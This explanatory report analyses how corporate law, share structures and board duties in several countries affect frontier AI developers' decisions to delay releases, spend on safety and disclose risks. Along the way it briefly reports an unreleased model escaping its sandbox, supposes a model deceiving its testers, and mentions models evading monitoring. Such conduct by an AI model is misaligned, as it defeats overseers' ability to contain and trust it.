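# How national corporate governance shapes safety incentives at frontier AI developers

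## Who runs an AI company, and under which country's law

Corporate governance is the laws, share rights and boards that determine who runs a company and whom those people answer to. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it as the relationships among a company's managers, board, shareholders and other stakeholders, a definition repeated in Sakar Law Office's *OECD's 2025 Insights on Board Responsibilities*. Stakeholders are the people a company's conduct affects, including employees, customers and the public, whether or not they own part of it.

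A country's corporate governance regime consists of its company law, stock-exchange rules and ownership customs. It matters for AI safety because companies train nearly all of the most capable AI models. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day. Its leaders choose how many people look for dangerous abilities in a new model, how much of what they find to publish, and whether to hold the model back. Caution can reduce revenue or lose the company its lead over a rival. Whether the leaders also lose their jobs depends on who can dismiss them, which differs between a company controlled by its founder in Texas, one controlled by a charity in Delaware, and one with employees on its board in Germany.

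### Shareholders, directors and managers

Shareholders vote at a general meeting, usually once a year, where they elect directors and approve a few major decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. They do not normally give orders about products. A shareholder who dislikes the way a company tests its models can vote for other directors, sell the shares or, in some cases, sue.

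The board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive, sets top managers' pay, approves the biggest decisions and oversees serious risks. Managers handle everything else, which in practice is nearly all the work of running the company.

Whoever can choose or remove most of a company's directors controls it. Each share usually carries one vote, but a company can separate voting power from ownership. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done this more than most. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of share, only one of them for sale to the public. Anthropic explains in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that one class elects a majority of the directors but has no claim on profits.

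Managers normally decide whether to release a model. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), an internal group at OpenAI assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough. A committee of OpenAI's parent charity can overrule that decision. Anthropic's arrangements are less clear. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that such questions go to the board.

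A board mostly influences releases through its power over the person who makes them. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about safety, so the episode is a poor test of whether a board would stop a dangerous release. It shows that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive can fail when staff and investors won't accept its use.

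### One board or two

American and British companies have a one-tier board, on which executives and outside directors sit together. The same person may manage the company and help supervise its management. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president and board chair. At SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI, Elon Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

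German law does not allow that combination in a stock corporation (*Aktiengesellschaft*, or AG). An AG must have two boards, and nobody may sit on both. The management board runs the company. The supervisory board appoints the managers, sets their pay, monitors them and approves major decisions. Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *Corporate Governance in Germany* gives the details that matter most for a manager's security:

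- Only the supervisory board can appoint or dismiss managers. Shareholders cannot take this power for themselves, even by rewriting the company's articles.
- A manager's term lasts at most five years, though the supervisory board can renew it.
- The supervisory board may end a term early only for an important reason, such as a gross breach of duty, an inability to manage, or a vote of no confidence by the shareholders' meeting.

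In Germany, shareholders elect the supervisory board, except that employees elect a third of its members in companies with more than 500 staff and half in those with more than 2,000. An investor who wants to remove a chief executive therefore has to persuade a board that investors may not fully control, and the board needs a reason for the dismissal. In principle, this could protect a manager who delays a profitable release, but it would protect a reckless one equally well.

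Japan and China don't fit neatly into either the one-tier or the two-tier model. Doyle, who curates an online governance library, groups Japan with the one-tier countries and China with the two-tier ones. But many Japanese companies also have statutory auditors, who monitor the directors without a vote on the board. In China the board of directors appoints the managers, as in America, and a separate board of supervisors has a much weaker monitoring role than its German counterpart. Since 2024 Chinese companies have been free to replace the supervisors with an audit committee. Of the 52 jurisdictions that the OECD (2025) compared, 24 prescribe a one-tier board, seven prescribe a two-tier board, 18 let companies choose and three have hybrids.

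### Why a London office does not bring in British company law

A company is governed by the company law of the country (or, in the United States, the state) where it is incorporated. That law determines what directors owe to shareholders, how votes work and who may sue the directors. American lawyers call this the internal affairs doctrine. Anthropic is based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs its board. German courts have traditionally applied the law of the place where a company has its real head office, although European Union law now requires them to recognize companies formed under the laws of other member states. Under either test, the location of a branch office does not affect which law applies.

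When an American developer opens an office in London or Tokyo, it often sets up a local subsidiary. British or Japanese law governs the subsidiary, but its only shareholder is the American parent. The subsidiary's directors have no say over what the parent trains or when it releases a model.

Safety regulation depends on where a company does business, so a developer must obey the rules of any market it sells into, wherever it is registered. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Employment law is also local, so staff at a foreign company's German office can elect a works council even though they have no right to seats on the parent's board. Stock exchanges also impose their own rules on every company they list.

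An AI company's product regulation, corporate law and listing rules can come from three different jurisdictions. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, has its headquarters in Shanghai and its registered office in the Cayman Islands, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and its shares trade in Hong Kong. Chinese regulators supervise its products, Cayman law governs its directors' duties, and Hong Kong's exchange sets many of its reporting requirements.

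Governments know that where a company is registered matters. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, began with an overseas holding company and had to unwind it after Chinese regulators introduced new rules, according to Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) describes moving its domicile to the mainland as a condition of filing for the IPO. The move changed the law that governs its shareholders' rights, although the laboratory and its staff stayed where they were.

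### Safety spending, disclosure and deployment pace

A governance rule affects safety only if it changes what a developer does. Three outcomes are worth following, and all are harder to observe than one might expect.

Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power that a developer gives to preventing harm from its models. Company accounts rarely help to measure it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) cites Anthropic's filing for an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which implies costs of about $34.5 billion. No accounting standard in the five countries requires a company to disclose how much of its costs went on safety. Outsiders instead look at the size of safety teams, the research they publish and the computing power that a company promises them, though a promise is weaker evidence than a budget. Even an honest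 company would struggle to separate safety spending from other spending, because much safety work also makes the product better.

Disclosure is what a developer tells regulators, investors and the public about its models' risks, test results and accidents. It is the easiest of the three to check, because one can see whether a document exists and compare its date with the model's release. Completeness is harder to check. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company governs itself because companies are "not required to make very much public". A developer that reports no incidents may have had none or may not have disclosed them.

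Deployment pace is how soon a developer puts a trained model into use, inside the company or outside it. Measuring it requires the date training ended and the date of first use. Public release dates are easy to find, but training dates and internal use are often secret. Internal use matters because staff may rely on a powerful model for months before customers see it. Researchers also need to know the reason for a delay before they count it as caution. China Money Network notes that demand for Moonshot's Kimi K3 strained the company's computing capacity, and a slow rollout under those conditions might reflect a shortage of chips.

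Companies are also hard to compare because they differ in much besides their governance. Lévesque compared Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether business structure affects conduct, and concluded that all three resolve tensions in favour of financial interest. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes legal form will change conduct. But all three are Delaware companies, so her comparison cannot show whether German or Chinese company law would lead to a different result.

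### The developers in late 2026

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit US company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. In the table, "listed" means that the public can buy a company's shares on a stock exchange.

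| Developer | Legal form | Place of incorporation | Controller | Listed or private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC | Delaware, US | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Private |
| Anthropic | PBC | Delaware, US | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Listed (Nasdaq) |
| Alphabet | Ordinary corporation | Delaware, US | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Listed (Nasdaq) |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's AI division; its London core is a private limited company | England, for the London core | Alphabet | Unlisted part of a listed group |
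| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Delaware, US | Founder Mark Zuckerberg | Listed (Nasdaq) |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Ordinary corporation | Texas, US | Elon Musk | Listed (Nasdaq) |
| DeepSeek | Limited company | China | Founder Liang Wenfeng | Private |
| Alibaba | Limited company | Cayman Islands | No outright controller; a partnership of senior executives nominates most directors | Listed (New York, Hong Kong) |
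| Moonshot | Limited company | China | Voting split not public; founder Yang Zhilin leads the company | Private |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Joint-stock company | China | Founders' group, the largest voting bloc | Listed (Hong Kong) |
| MiniMax | Limited company | Cayman Islands | Founder Yan Junjie | Listed (Hong Kong) |
| Aleph Alpha | Limited company (GmbH) | Germany | Private shareholders | Private |
| Sakana AI | Stock company (*kabushiki kaisha*) | Japan | Private shareholders | Private |
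| SB Intuitions | Stock company | Japan | SoftBank Corp. | Unlisted subsidiary of a listed parent |
| Stability AI | Private limited company | England | Private shareholders | Private |

The last column changed quickly in 2026. SpaceX was due to list in the second week of June, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*. Anthropic followed in November, and announced on the 20th that it had closed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has delayed its IPO to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Moonshot has filed in Hong Kong and, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, may also list in Shanghai. Listed companies must publish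 accounts and describe their main risks to investors, so outsiders know far more about Anthropic's voting arrangements than about Moonshot's.

DeepSeek remains private but no longer relies only on its founder, Liang, for funding. It took its first outside money in June. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised. State-backed institutions joined a larger round in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

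Every American developer in the table has a controller, which is unusual for large US companies. Textbooks usually describe such companies as having many small shareholders and no dominant one, and OECD figures cited by the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management support this: the three largest shareholders hold more than half the equity in 17% of US companies, compared with 20% in Britain and 62% in Germany. Most of the developers' controllers rely on special voting or appointment rights rather than the size of their stake. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns 26% of OpenAI and can remove all of its directors. Pressure from dispersed shareholders, the usual explanation for short-termism in American business, reaches these companies only through a founder, a charity or a trust.

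The table also exaggerates the weight of Germany, Japan and Britain. Its last four companies build models, but none is at the frontier. No frontier developer falls under German or Japanese company law, and Britain's only frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, has an American parent. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed the legal structures of eight leading developers. All eight were American or Chinese, and DeepMind appeared only as part of Google.

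Claims about how German, Japanese or British governance would affect a frontier developer therefore rest on the text of the law and on experience in other industries. Even a new German developer might not test the German system for some time, because start-ups there usually register as a GmbH, a simpler kind of limited company that generally needs no supervisory board until it has more than 500 employees. Until then, its shareholders can appoint and dismiss the managers directly.

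## How control and ownership change the decision to delay a release

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and its safety staff ask for more time before the release. Whoever controls the company has to weigh the money and standing that a delay would cost against a harm that would fall mostly on other people. A simple inequality shows where ownership enters that choice. The controller delays when

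f·C + B < μ·Δp·H

The left side is what the controller personally loses by waiting. The right side is the value the controller puts on the harm avoided.

- C is the profit the company loses through the delay.
- f is the controller's share of that profit.
- B is the personal cost of delay to the controller: lost prestige, a higher risk of dismissal, harder fundraising.
- Δp is the amount by which the extra safety work cuts the chance of a disaster.
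- H is the harm a disaster would do to people outside the company.
- μ is the weight the controller gives that harm. At 0 the controller ignores outsiders, and at 1 a dollar of harm to a stranger counts as much as a dollar of the controller's own. Conviction, legal duty and liability can all raise it.

Managers usually make the release decision, as at OpenAI, so the controller's power to dismiss them belongs in their B.

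### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that the delay costs $1 billion in profit and cuts the chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm and B is zero, the delay averts $2 billion of expected harm.

A controller who bears all the lost profit delays only if μ exceeds 0.5. A founder who controls the company with 10% of the equity loses $100 million and delays if μ exceeds 0.05. The founder can care a tenth as much about strangers and still delay, because other shareholders bear most of the lost profit. On the same figures, the OpenAI Foundation, with its 26% stake, would delay if its μ exceeded 0.13.

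Economists usually treat a gap between control and ownership as a problem, since it lets controllers spend other people's money on their own projects. Here the gap encourages caution by reducing the controller's share of the losses from delay, but it can also lead to too much delay. A controller who has no stake and loses nothing personally from a delay would choose it for any μ above zero, even if it cost the company $1 billion and averted only $1 million of harm. The inequality also leaves out what customers lose while they wait for a useful product.

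Setting B, the personal cost of delay, to zero makes the founder look too willing to delay. A personal cost of $100 million raises the sole owner's threshold only from 0.5 to 0.55, but it doubles the founder's, from 0.05 to 0.1. At $1.9 billion, the founder would not delay even with a μ of 1. For someone already worth billions, losing money through a delay may matter less than seeing a rival take the lead. B may well determine most founders' choices, and outsiders cannot measure it.

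The controller also has to guess Δp and H, and people who know the field disagree widely about both. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI committee that can halt a release, put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He wrote that most people could die if it happened. If H is $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the sole owner's threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.005. A controller who shares Christiano's view would delay under almost any ownership structure, while one who thinks the danger is imaginary would never delay.

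### Rivals who will not wait

If rivals release similar models while this company waits, and so cause 90% of the averted risk anyway, the delay cuts the world's risk by 0.02 percentage points instead of 0.2 and averts $200 million of expected harm instead of $2 billion. Both thresholds rise tenfold, so the founder needs a μ above 0.5 and the sole owner needs a μ above 5. The sole owner never delays, because that would require caring more than five times as much about strangers' losses as about their own.

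The argument behind that 90% appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and a ceiling, here called k, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

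In one model of an AI race, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", the degree to which it minds losing. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but it also runs a larger risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these two effects balance at a safety level of s = k/(e·n), where n is the number of teams and k is the weight of capability relative to safety in deciding who wins. The safety level is capped at 1, which means complete safety. With k and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and disaster follows half the time. With five teams, it follows 80% of the time. If the enmity between two teams is halved to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

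If the two teams in the race can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead.

The model has one race and one winner, with no customers, courts or regulators. Real developers compete over successive releases and the lead changes hands, so winning any single round is worth less than Armstrong and colleagues assumed. Still, e, which measures how much a developer minds losing to a rival, is useful for thinking about governance. A founder who cannot bear to lose to a particular rival has a high e. A foundation whose purpose is to make AI benefit everyone should, in principle, care much less about who builds it.

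Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described the same trap as a collective action problem in which companies may all be better off if all are careful, but each gains by being a little less careful than the rest. They listed five conditions that make cooperation easier: trust between the companies, large shared gains from cooperating, little to lose if others cheat, little to gain by cheating, and a shared loss if cooperation fails. They presented the race as a possibility and left open how much it depends on who is developing AI.

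In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how it divides its computing power and how much of its research AI performs. The company adds that it would expect these numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pace, which comes close to admitting that its current choices depend on its rivals'.

### Why caution might pay anyway

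One objection to the race argument is that safety attracts recruits and customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the effect a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This lowers both C and B in the inequality.

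The evidence is a chief executive's account of his own company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is only half persuaded. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he suspects that some job candidates cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, and points out that a company that leads its rivals towards better safety also leads them towards more powerful AI. The argument is also weaker for delay than for safety in general, because a company cannot sell a model it is holding back, even if its published tests attract recruits.

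A second objection is that a disaster could destroy the company that caused it. If a disaster would wipe out a company worth V, the condition for delay becomes f·(C − Δp·V) + B < μ·Δp·H. On the invented figures, self-interest alone justifies the delay once the company is worth more than $500 billion, and Alphabet is worth well over that.

Owners' fear of losing their company holds up better under competition than concern for outsiders does. If a rival causes the disaster, the rival goes bankrupt and the careful company survives, unless the public turns on the whole industry. But owners can't lose more than their company is worth. A company worth $500 billion that does $1 trillion of harm can pay for at most half of it, and a start-up with little to lose has even less reason to wait.

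OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best available test of whether a company in a race will delay. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test it. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI later said that in September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". No agreement with rivals required OpenAI to pause, so companies in a race do sometimes delay.

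But OpenAI had unusually little to lose by waiting. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists resignations, public warnings from former researchers and security disclosures among the pressures on the company that September, so its leaders also stood to suffer personally if they carried on. OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra and was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. With a strong new product and too few chips, it gave up less by pausing work on the next one.

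### Which term each mechanism moves

The governance mechanisms in the five countries mostly act on the controller's share, personal cost and concern for outsiders.

| Mechanism | Main terms | How it could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duties and stakeholder law | μ, B | Tell or allow directors to count harm to outsiders; settle who can sue over a costly delay |
| Public benefit corporation | μ, B | Gives directors a legal reason to put a public benefit ahead of some profit |
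| Profit cap | f | Once investors reach the cap, they lose nothing more by waiting |
| Foundation or trust | f, μ | Gives control to people with a mission and little or no personal stake in profit |
| Dual-class shares | f, B | Let a founder with a small stake keep control and ignore calls for dismissal |
| Employee board seats | B | Make it harder for shareholders to remove a cautious manager, or a reckless one |
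| State ownership | μ, B | Lets officials decide which harms count and whose career suffers |
| Parent company | C, B | Makes the whole group's losses count; lets the parent replace the laboratory's head |

Liability affects μ from outside the company by making the company pay for some of the harm it causes. Amodei wants developers to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and also wants regulation. Mowshowitz agrees that liability "cannot do the job on its own".

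A German supervisory board or a Delaware charter can make one company more willing to delay a release, but none of these mechanisms restrains its rivals, so they don't reduce the 90% of the risk that other companies would create anyway. Rules about reporting risks to the board do affect Δp in one sense, because a controller can act only on dangers that someone has reported.

### Safety spending and disclosure

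The same reasoning applies to safety spending. If we leave B aside, a controller keeps spending until the last dollar averts f/μ dollars of expected harm. With a μ of 0.5, a sole owner stops when a further dollar would avert less than $2 of harm, while a founder with 10% of the equity stops at 20 cents. Spending should be easier to win than delay, because investors notice a missed release, whereas few chief executives risk dismissal for hiring more safety researchers. Rivals also matter differently, because they can adopt a safety technique once its inventor publishes it, so one company's spending can reduce risk elsewhere.

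For disclosure, C is what the company loses when it frightens customers, invites lawsuits and gives hints to competitors. The benefit is lower risk, which follows only if regulators, users or other developers act on the published test results. Outsiders can punish only what they can see, so a company that reports its risks exposes itself to punishment if it later ignores them. This gives a controller who wants freedom to act a reason to say little. In the race model, news of a hazard may help everyone, but news that a rival has nearly caught up may make both companies less careful.

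### Limits that every developer shares

Anthropic is willing to take some steps alone, but not to bear the main burden of slowing down alone. In September, Amodei (2026) set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, which gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee. The second, limits on the pace of progress among developers in democratic countries, needs the whole industry and, for some kinds of coordination, government support. The third is coordination with authoritarian states. Amodei argued that pauses made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that the time would now be useful. In terms of the inequality, he is claiming that Δp has risen.

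In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) also concluded that Anthropic will accept evaluators, but will accept the other measures only if they apply across the industry. He reads the prospectus as presenting AI that builds its successors as the core of the business plan, without which the company would lose to its rivals. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and announced voluntary first steps towards the legislation he wants.

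Under the inequality, a company might refuse to delay alone but welcome a rule that binds every developer. If every developer waits, Δp returns to its full value, and C falls because customers cannot leave for a newer model elsewhere and much of the profit is delayed rather than lost. Each cell in this table gives the μ above which the controller delays when B is zero. The last column uses another invented figure, a cost of $200 million for a shared delay instead of $1 billion.

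| Controller's share of profit | No rivals | Rivals cause 90% of the risk anyway | Every developer waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 26% | 0.13 | 1.3 | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Shared limits affect the threshold more than ownership does. Cutting the controller's share from 100% to 10% lowers the threshold tenfold, while a shared limit lowers it fiftyfold for a company in a race.

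In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that the post does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty.

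Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures, offered to collaborate, and named three drawbacks of using this measure as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news account of the reply, gives the details:

- The measure misses what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scores 137 against o3's 149 on a combined measure of ability, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
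- Developers could game it by changing their training so that the score worsens while the model stays just as able.
- It could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how far AI speeds up AI research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), writing from outside the companies, reach a similar conclusion in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think a limit on perplexity would be good, but easy to game and weaker than other proposals. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another worry from Anthropic's reply, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

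Shared limits may also favour some developers over others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei was asking for a slowdown while his company was winning, and doubted that the industry should police itself. The inequality gives the first objection some support, because a rule that freezes the order of the race can leave the leader no worse off, or even better off. However, Karpf also reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind by his account, responded favourably.

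The agreement companies have signed is much milder. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September six of them accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight in a voluntary accord with the White House. A real limit on capability would be harder to sustain, since a developer gains most from breaking it when everyone else obeys. Agreements between competitors to hold back products can also break antitrust law, which helps explain why Amodei wants governments involved. His embedded evaluators are meant to make cheating visible. Without such a check, each controller has to guess whether rivals are waiting, and a controller who guesses that they aren't is again in the situation shown in the middle column of the table.

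## What directors owe to shareholders, employees and the public

Directors' duties are the legal standards for how a board uses its power. A court can order a director who breaches them to repay what the company lost. In the inequality for delay, these duties affect the personal cost B and the weight μ. For an AI developer, the main question is whether directors face more legal risk for holding back a profitable model or for rushing out a dangerous one.

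In all five countries directors owe these duties mainly to the company, so the company is normally the one that sues. Directors rarely choose to have the company sue them, but a derivative suit lets a shareholder sue on its behalf. Any money recovered goes to the company, not to people injured by its product.

| Law | Holding needed to start a derivative suit | Main further hurdle |
|---|---|---|
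| Delaware | One share, held when the disputed events took place | Show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue |
| Texas | A listed company may require up to 3% | Ask the board to act first |
| England | One share | Get the court's permission |
| Germany (AG) | 1% of the share capital, or shares with a nominal value of €100,000 | Get the court's permission |
| Japan | Usually one share, held for six months in a listed company | Ask the company to sue and wait 60 days |
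| China | Any stake in a limited company; 1% held for 180 days in a joint-stock company | Ask the company's supervisors or board first |

### Delaware and the decision to wait

Shareholder primacy is the rule or custom that directors run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit. One of Delaware's plainest rulings on it, *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), concerned Craigslist, a classified-advertising site that charged for very few listings. Its two controlling shareholders wanted to keep it that way. They adopted a "poison pill" that would have stopped eBay, which owned 28% of the company, from building a larger stake, and eBay sued. The two argued that they were protecting a culture of public service. The court struck the pill down, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation cannot use their powers for a purpose that rejects increasing its value to shareholders.

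The eBay ruling is less alarming for a cautious AI developer than it sounds, because eBay had not challenged the free listings themselves and the court did not order Craigslist to charge for them. Delaware judges apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors made a defensible choice if they had no personal stake in it, informed themselves and acted in good faith. A board that delays a model can say that a disaster would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. By the earlier figures, the company's self-interest alone can justify a delay that costs a very valuable company $1 billion, so the board can defend the delay as good for shareholders.

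Directors of an ordinary corporation run into legal trouble mainly if they announce that they would sacrifice shareholders' money to benefit the world with no prospect of a return. Alphabet's and Meta's boards therefore have a reason to describe caution as good business, whatever their motives. Directors of public benefit corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic can be more open about their motives, since they must weigh a public benefit. Shareholder primacy is stricter when a board sells control of the company for cash, because the board must then seek the best price reasonably available and can't prefer a careful buyer to a higher bidder.

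### The oversight duty

A board that rushes a release faces more legal risk from the duty of oversight, though still not much. This duty requires directors to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board, and to heed those reports. It comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, about a health-care company that made illegal payments to doctors. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors can breach it in two ways. They can utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or they can set one up and then consciously ignore the risks it reports.

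Either way, the shareholder has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their job. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but they cannot excuse bad faith.

For two decades, judges dismissed nearly every suit accusing directors of failing to oversee their company. That changed with a suit over Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular time set aside to discuss it. Managers had seen worrying test results, but the board's minutes did not show that these reached the directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

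Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed shareholders to sue the directors over their oversight of aircraft safety, for which the board had no committee. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to create a safety committee, keep at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.

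In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Shareholders sued again, and the case went to the same judge. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the second suit in August. The new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and the board had discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. The shareholders listed 95 pages of warnings the directors had received, but Zurn treated most of them as evidence that the reporting system worked.

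One warning was that employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. According to a 2023 report to directors, efforts to fix this had not yet brought meaningful improvement. But managers were working on the problem, and Zurn held that a flawed effort is very different from a conscious disregard of duty. She also treated production targets as business decisions, which the law presumes directors make in good faith.

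The first Boeing case changed what the board heard about safety, but it is harder to say whether it made the aircraft safer. Boeing sometimes delayed production increases when defects appeared, yet after the blowout the regulator still alleged 97 breaches of its rules at Boeing and a key supplier.

### An AI developer's board in court

Suppose a Delaware developer releases a model, criminals use it to cause a disaster, the company loses billions of dollars, and a shareholder sues the directors. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) analyzes a similar case for companies whose AI rewrites its own code or training with little human review.

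The shareholder first looks for a reporting system. If the results of tests for dangerous abilities went to the chief executive but never to the board, the company resembles Blue Bell. Kevin Frazier's doubts about the role of Anthropic's board are relevant, although a board can receive safety reports without deciding on releases.

The court would then have to decide whether model safety is mission critical. It plausibly is at OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell little besides AI models and services built on them. Stanford Law School argues that Alphabet could not escape the doctrine by pointing to its other products, since the test is how central the risk is to the company. But no court has applied the doctrine to AI safety, and the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* notes that Delaware's judges have given no clear test for what is mission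 critical.

Shareholders who sue directors for poor oversight may find it hardest to show that the risk was a legal one. Delaware courts distinguish a company's business risks from its compliance with the law and have not held directors liable merely for misjudging a business risk. When hackers used the software company SolarWinds to reach thousands of its customers, shareholders lost their oversight suit because they lacked facts showing bad faith.

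California has made this step easier. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use of their models. A board that learns its company is ignoring these rules has notice of a breach of law. But according to Stanford's post, a breach of SB 53 is only one of several facts a shareholder would need.

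The shareholder must also show that the directors had a warning resembling the harm and consciously failed to act on it. Under the reasoning in the second Boeing case, a report that the model deceives its testers might not count if criminals caused the disaster by using the model to attack a power grid. OpenAI paused training after a model escaped its sandbox, and a board that heard of such an escape and backed a pause would be very hard to sue.

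Directors risk liability if they never ask about danger, or if they ignore a specific warning of illegality. A board that receives regular reports, asks questions and then approves a risky release will probably not be liable. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) similarly argues that AI in general does not turn the oversight duty into liability for negligence. The duty encourages companies to gather and report information, which helps a controller who wants to be careful, but it puts little pressure on one who doesn't.

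One firm limit is that directors cannot be loyal to a Delaware company by breaking the law for profit, as the court held in a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a mining company accused of knowingly flouting safety laws. If a board chose to release a model illegally because the fine would cost less than a delay, its directors would breach their duty even if they were right about the cost.

### Texas and Delaware make suits harder

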